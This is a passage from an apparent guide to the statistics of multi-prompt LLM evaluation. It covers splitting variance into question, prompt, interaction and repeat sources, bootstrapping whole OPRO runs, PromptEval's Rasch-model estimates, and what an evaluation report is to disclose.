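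Some of A's gain from OPRO may come from added advice on how to choose a department, so the tester should label prompts that contain such advice and compare them with each other. The weak wordings barely transfer between the models. A scores lowest, at 55% and 59%, on two wordings where B scores 75% and 73%.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

A model's average score would change with different messages, different prompts or another run of the same test. For one model at fixed settings, a simplified version of Messing's formula gives the variance of the average as

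```
question / N  +  prompt / V  +  interaction / (N × V)
              +  repeat / (N × V × R)
```

for N questions, V prompts and R repeats. Each word stands for a variance:

- *Question* variance arises because some messages are harder than others under every prompt.
- *Prompt* variance arises because some prompts are better than others overall.
- *Interaction* variance arises because a prompt can help with some messages and hurt with others.
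- *Repeat* variance arises because a model can answer the same message differently under the same prompt.

A statistical program can estimate all four together with a mixed-effects model. Suppose it gives 0.100, 0.001, 0.030 and 0.051 for model A on the nine prompts that people wrote, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The prompt variance is only about 0.5% of the total, but its square root is 0.032, so prompts typically differ by about 3 points. The formula then shows what each way of spending answers would achieve:

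| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 300 messages, 1 run | 300 | 4.0 points |
| 1 prompt, 300 messages, 9 runs | 2,700 | 3.8 points |
| 1 prompt, 2,700 messages, 1 run | 2,700 | 3.3 points |
| 9 prompts, 300 messages, 1 run | 2,700 | 2.2 points |
| 9 prompts, 300 messages, 3 runs | 8,100 | 2.1 points |

Using nine prompts reduces the standard error much more than running one prompt nine times. Adding messages doesn't remove the uncertainty from the choice of prompt either, because the prompt variance isn't divided by N. A tester who ignored that variance would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points for the first design and 0.8 for the third, so the error bars would shrink around one prompt's score. Messing found this effect when language models judged chatbot conversations. With one judge and one prompt, intervals that should have contained the true value 95%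 of the time did so only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 conversations.

Repeating a run has a limited effect because a model often gives the same result each time. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on a programming benchmark. At those values, even unlimited repeats would remove only 5% to 41% of the variance in a score from one prompt.

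Some repeats are still necessary, because otherwise random changes in the answers can look like effects of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question only once in *Brittlebench*, so they describe their estimate of prompt variance as an upper bound. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs of the same model accounted for 10–34% of the variance in its outputs. In the worked test, repeating 50 of the 300 messages would probably be enough to estimate the variance between runs.

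Gao and colleagues found that system prompts that worked well on one IFBench request tended to work well on others, but this was not true on AIME. A small set of questions is therefore a safer guide to the best prompt on IFBench than on AIME.

The right error bar also depends on whether the claim is about accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on all similar questions, a distinction drawn in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). In the example, the standard error of A's average is 2.1 points for messages of this type in general, but 1.1 points for these 300 messages alone, because the second figure excludes the variance between questions.

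When two models answer the same questions, the tester should analyse the difference between their scores on each question, because much of the question difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same split into question and repeat variance to these paired differences. Here, B beats A on all nine human-written prompts. The 95% interval for its 3-point lead is 1.6 to 4.4 points, allowing only for the choice of prompts. If the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 30 points from message to message, the interval for new messages is about −0.6 to 6.6 points. B's lead is consistent across these wordings, but it might not hold for other messages.

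### Resampling whole optimisation runs

Confidence intervals for OPRO's prompts need a different calculation, because prompts from the same run are related.

The *bootstrap* is a common way to calculate an interval. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the data, with replacement, and records how much the average changes. For OPRO, the tester should draw whole runs and keep all the prompts in each. If A's first run comes up twice and its third run once, the new sample contains the scores 75, 80 and 85 twice and 84, 91 and 92 once.

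On model A, the three runs tuned for it have means of 80, 92 and 89:

| Unit of resampling | 95% interval for the mean of 87% |
|---|---|
| Single prompts | About 83% to 91% |
| Whole runs | 80% to 92% |

The second interval is wider because the first run did much worse than the others, and another run might do as badly. It is still too narrow, since three runs allow only ten combinations. The usual formula for three independent values gives a margin of more than 15 points either way, so the tester can say very little about what a typical OPRO run on A would produce.

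Published work also often uses three runs. *SEPO* (2026), which presents an optimiser that edits prompts section by section, reports the mean and standard deviation over three runs for each method and benchmark. Liu and colleagues do the same, and treat their optimiser's leads over the next-best method on HotpotQA and PUPA as ties because the gaps are within one standard deviation. *SPLICE* points out that fixing the program's random seed doesn't make a run repeatable if the model still samples its words at random. Differences between runs can therefore come from both the program's random choices and the model's sampling.

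The baseline needs repeating too. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026), a study of a commercial AI agent, ran its optimiser three times and found an average gain of 3.27 points over the old descriptions of the agent's skills, with a standard deviation of 0.78. It evaluated a human-written set of descriptions only once, so the uncertainty in comparisons with that set is unknown. One skill got worse in all three optimiser runs, by 1.9 to 3.7 points, a drop that could have been mistaken for chance after a single run.

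The same rule applies to the other sources. Each employee wrote one prompt, so the tester can resample those prompts individually. The nine paraphrases all came from one model and one instruction, so their spread is weak evidence of what another paraphrasing model would write.

### Estimating the scores from fewer answers

Running every prompt on every question gets expensive with hundreds of prompts. PromptEval, which Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, runs a small part of the grid and estimates the rest. Its simplest version gives each prompt a quality θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that

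```
chance of a right answer = 1 / [1 + exp(−(θ − β))]
```

The chance is 50% when quality equals difficulty, and 80% when quality is 1.4 higher. This is the *Rasch model*, which educational researchers use to compare pupils who have answered different questions.

In the worked test, one run of 40 prompts on 300 messages takes 12,000 answers per model. PromptEval might use 1,200 of them, chosen so that each prompt is tested on 30 messages and each message with four prompts. It fits the θ and β values to these results and predicts the missing ones. Suppose the tested model answers 24 of a prompt's 30 messages correctly, or 80%, but those messages were fairly easy and PromptEval predicts 75% on the other 270. The estimated accuracy for that prompt is (24 + 0.75 × 270) / 300, or 75.5%.

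More advanced versions of PromptEval also use features of the prompts, such as embeddings or punctuation, so that results for one prompt help to predict the scores of similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU with 15 open models and 100 prompt templates. It estimated the distribution of scores accurately with about as many answers as a full evaluation of two templates would normally need. The extremes took more answers to estimate than the median. With only 20 templates, PromptEval had a smaller advantage over simple averages.

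The method depends on several assumptions:

- **The list of prompts is fixed.** Maia Polo and colleagues leave sets that change during a search to future work. A tester can still use PromptEval on OPRO's prompts after fixing the list.
- **Quality and difficulty are enough to predict a result.** In the simplest version, a prompt that is better on one question is better on all of them. That is a poor fit for prompts that help with some messages and hurt with others.
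- **Answers are independent once quality and difficulty are known.** Near-duplicate questions would break this assumption.

PromptEval would save little in this example, because the six OPRO runs need 180,000 answers and a full run of the final list on both models needs only 24,000. PromptEval would be more useful for a list of several hundred prompts, or for repeating the test on many new models. Even then, the tester should run the weak wordings in full, because the lowest scores are the hardest to estimate.

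### What the report must disclose

*SPLICE* lists details that papers on prompt optimisation often leave out, including the seed prompt, the rules for reading answers and the number of candidates. The International Network also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. For a test like this one, the report should include:

- the purpose of the test, and the users whom the human-written prompts represent
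- each model's exact version and provider, the dates of the test, and the temperature, reasoning effort and output limit
- how the questions were divided, and whether anyone saw test results before the list was final
- each optimiser's settings, including the optimiser model, seed prompts, meta-prompt, number of candidates and number of runs, with failed runs counted
- all 40 prompts with their sources, and the run and step for each optimiser prompt
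- the number of prompts rejected from each source, with the reasons
- the marking program or judge prompt, and the number of unreadable answers
- every prompt's score on every model, with the mean, spread and lowest score for each source
- the number of repeats, and whether each interval covers new questions, new prompts, new runs or some combination of them
- any changes to the plan after the test set was opened
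- who paid for the test, and any ties to the developers of the models or optimisers

Some of this may need to stay private. The Canadian government guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends openness by default, except for methods that would help people misuse a model and test questions that could end up in training data. Weak wordings for sorting customer messages are harmless to publish. If the same search found wordings that get past a model's safeguards, the tester should send them to the developer and publish only a general description of the method.
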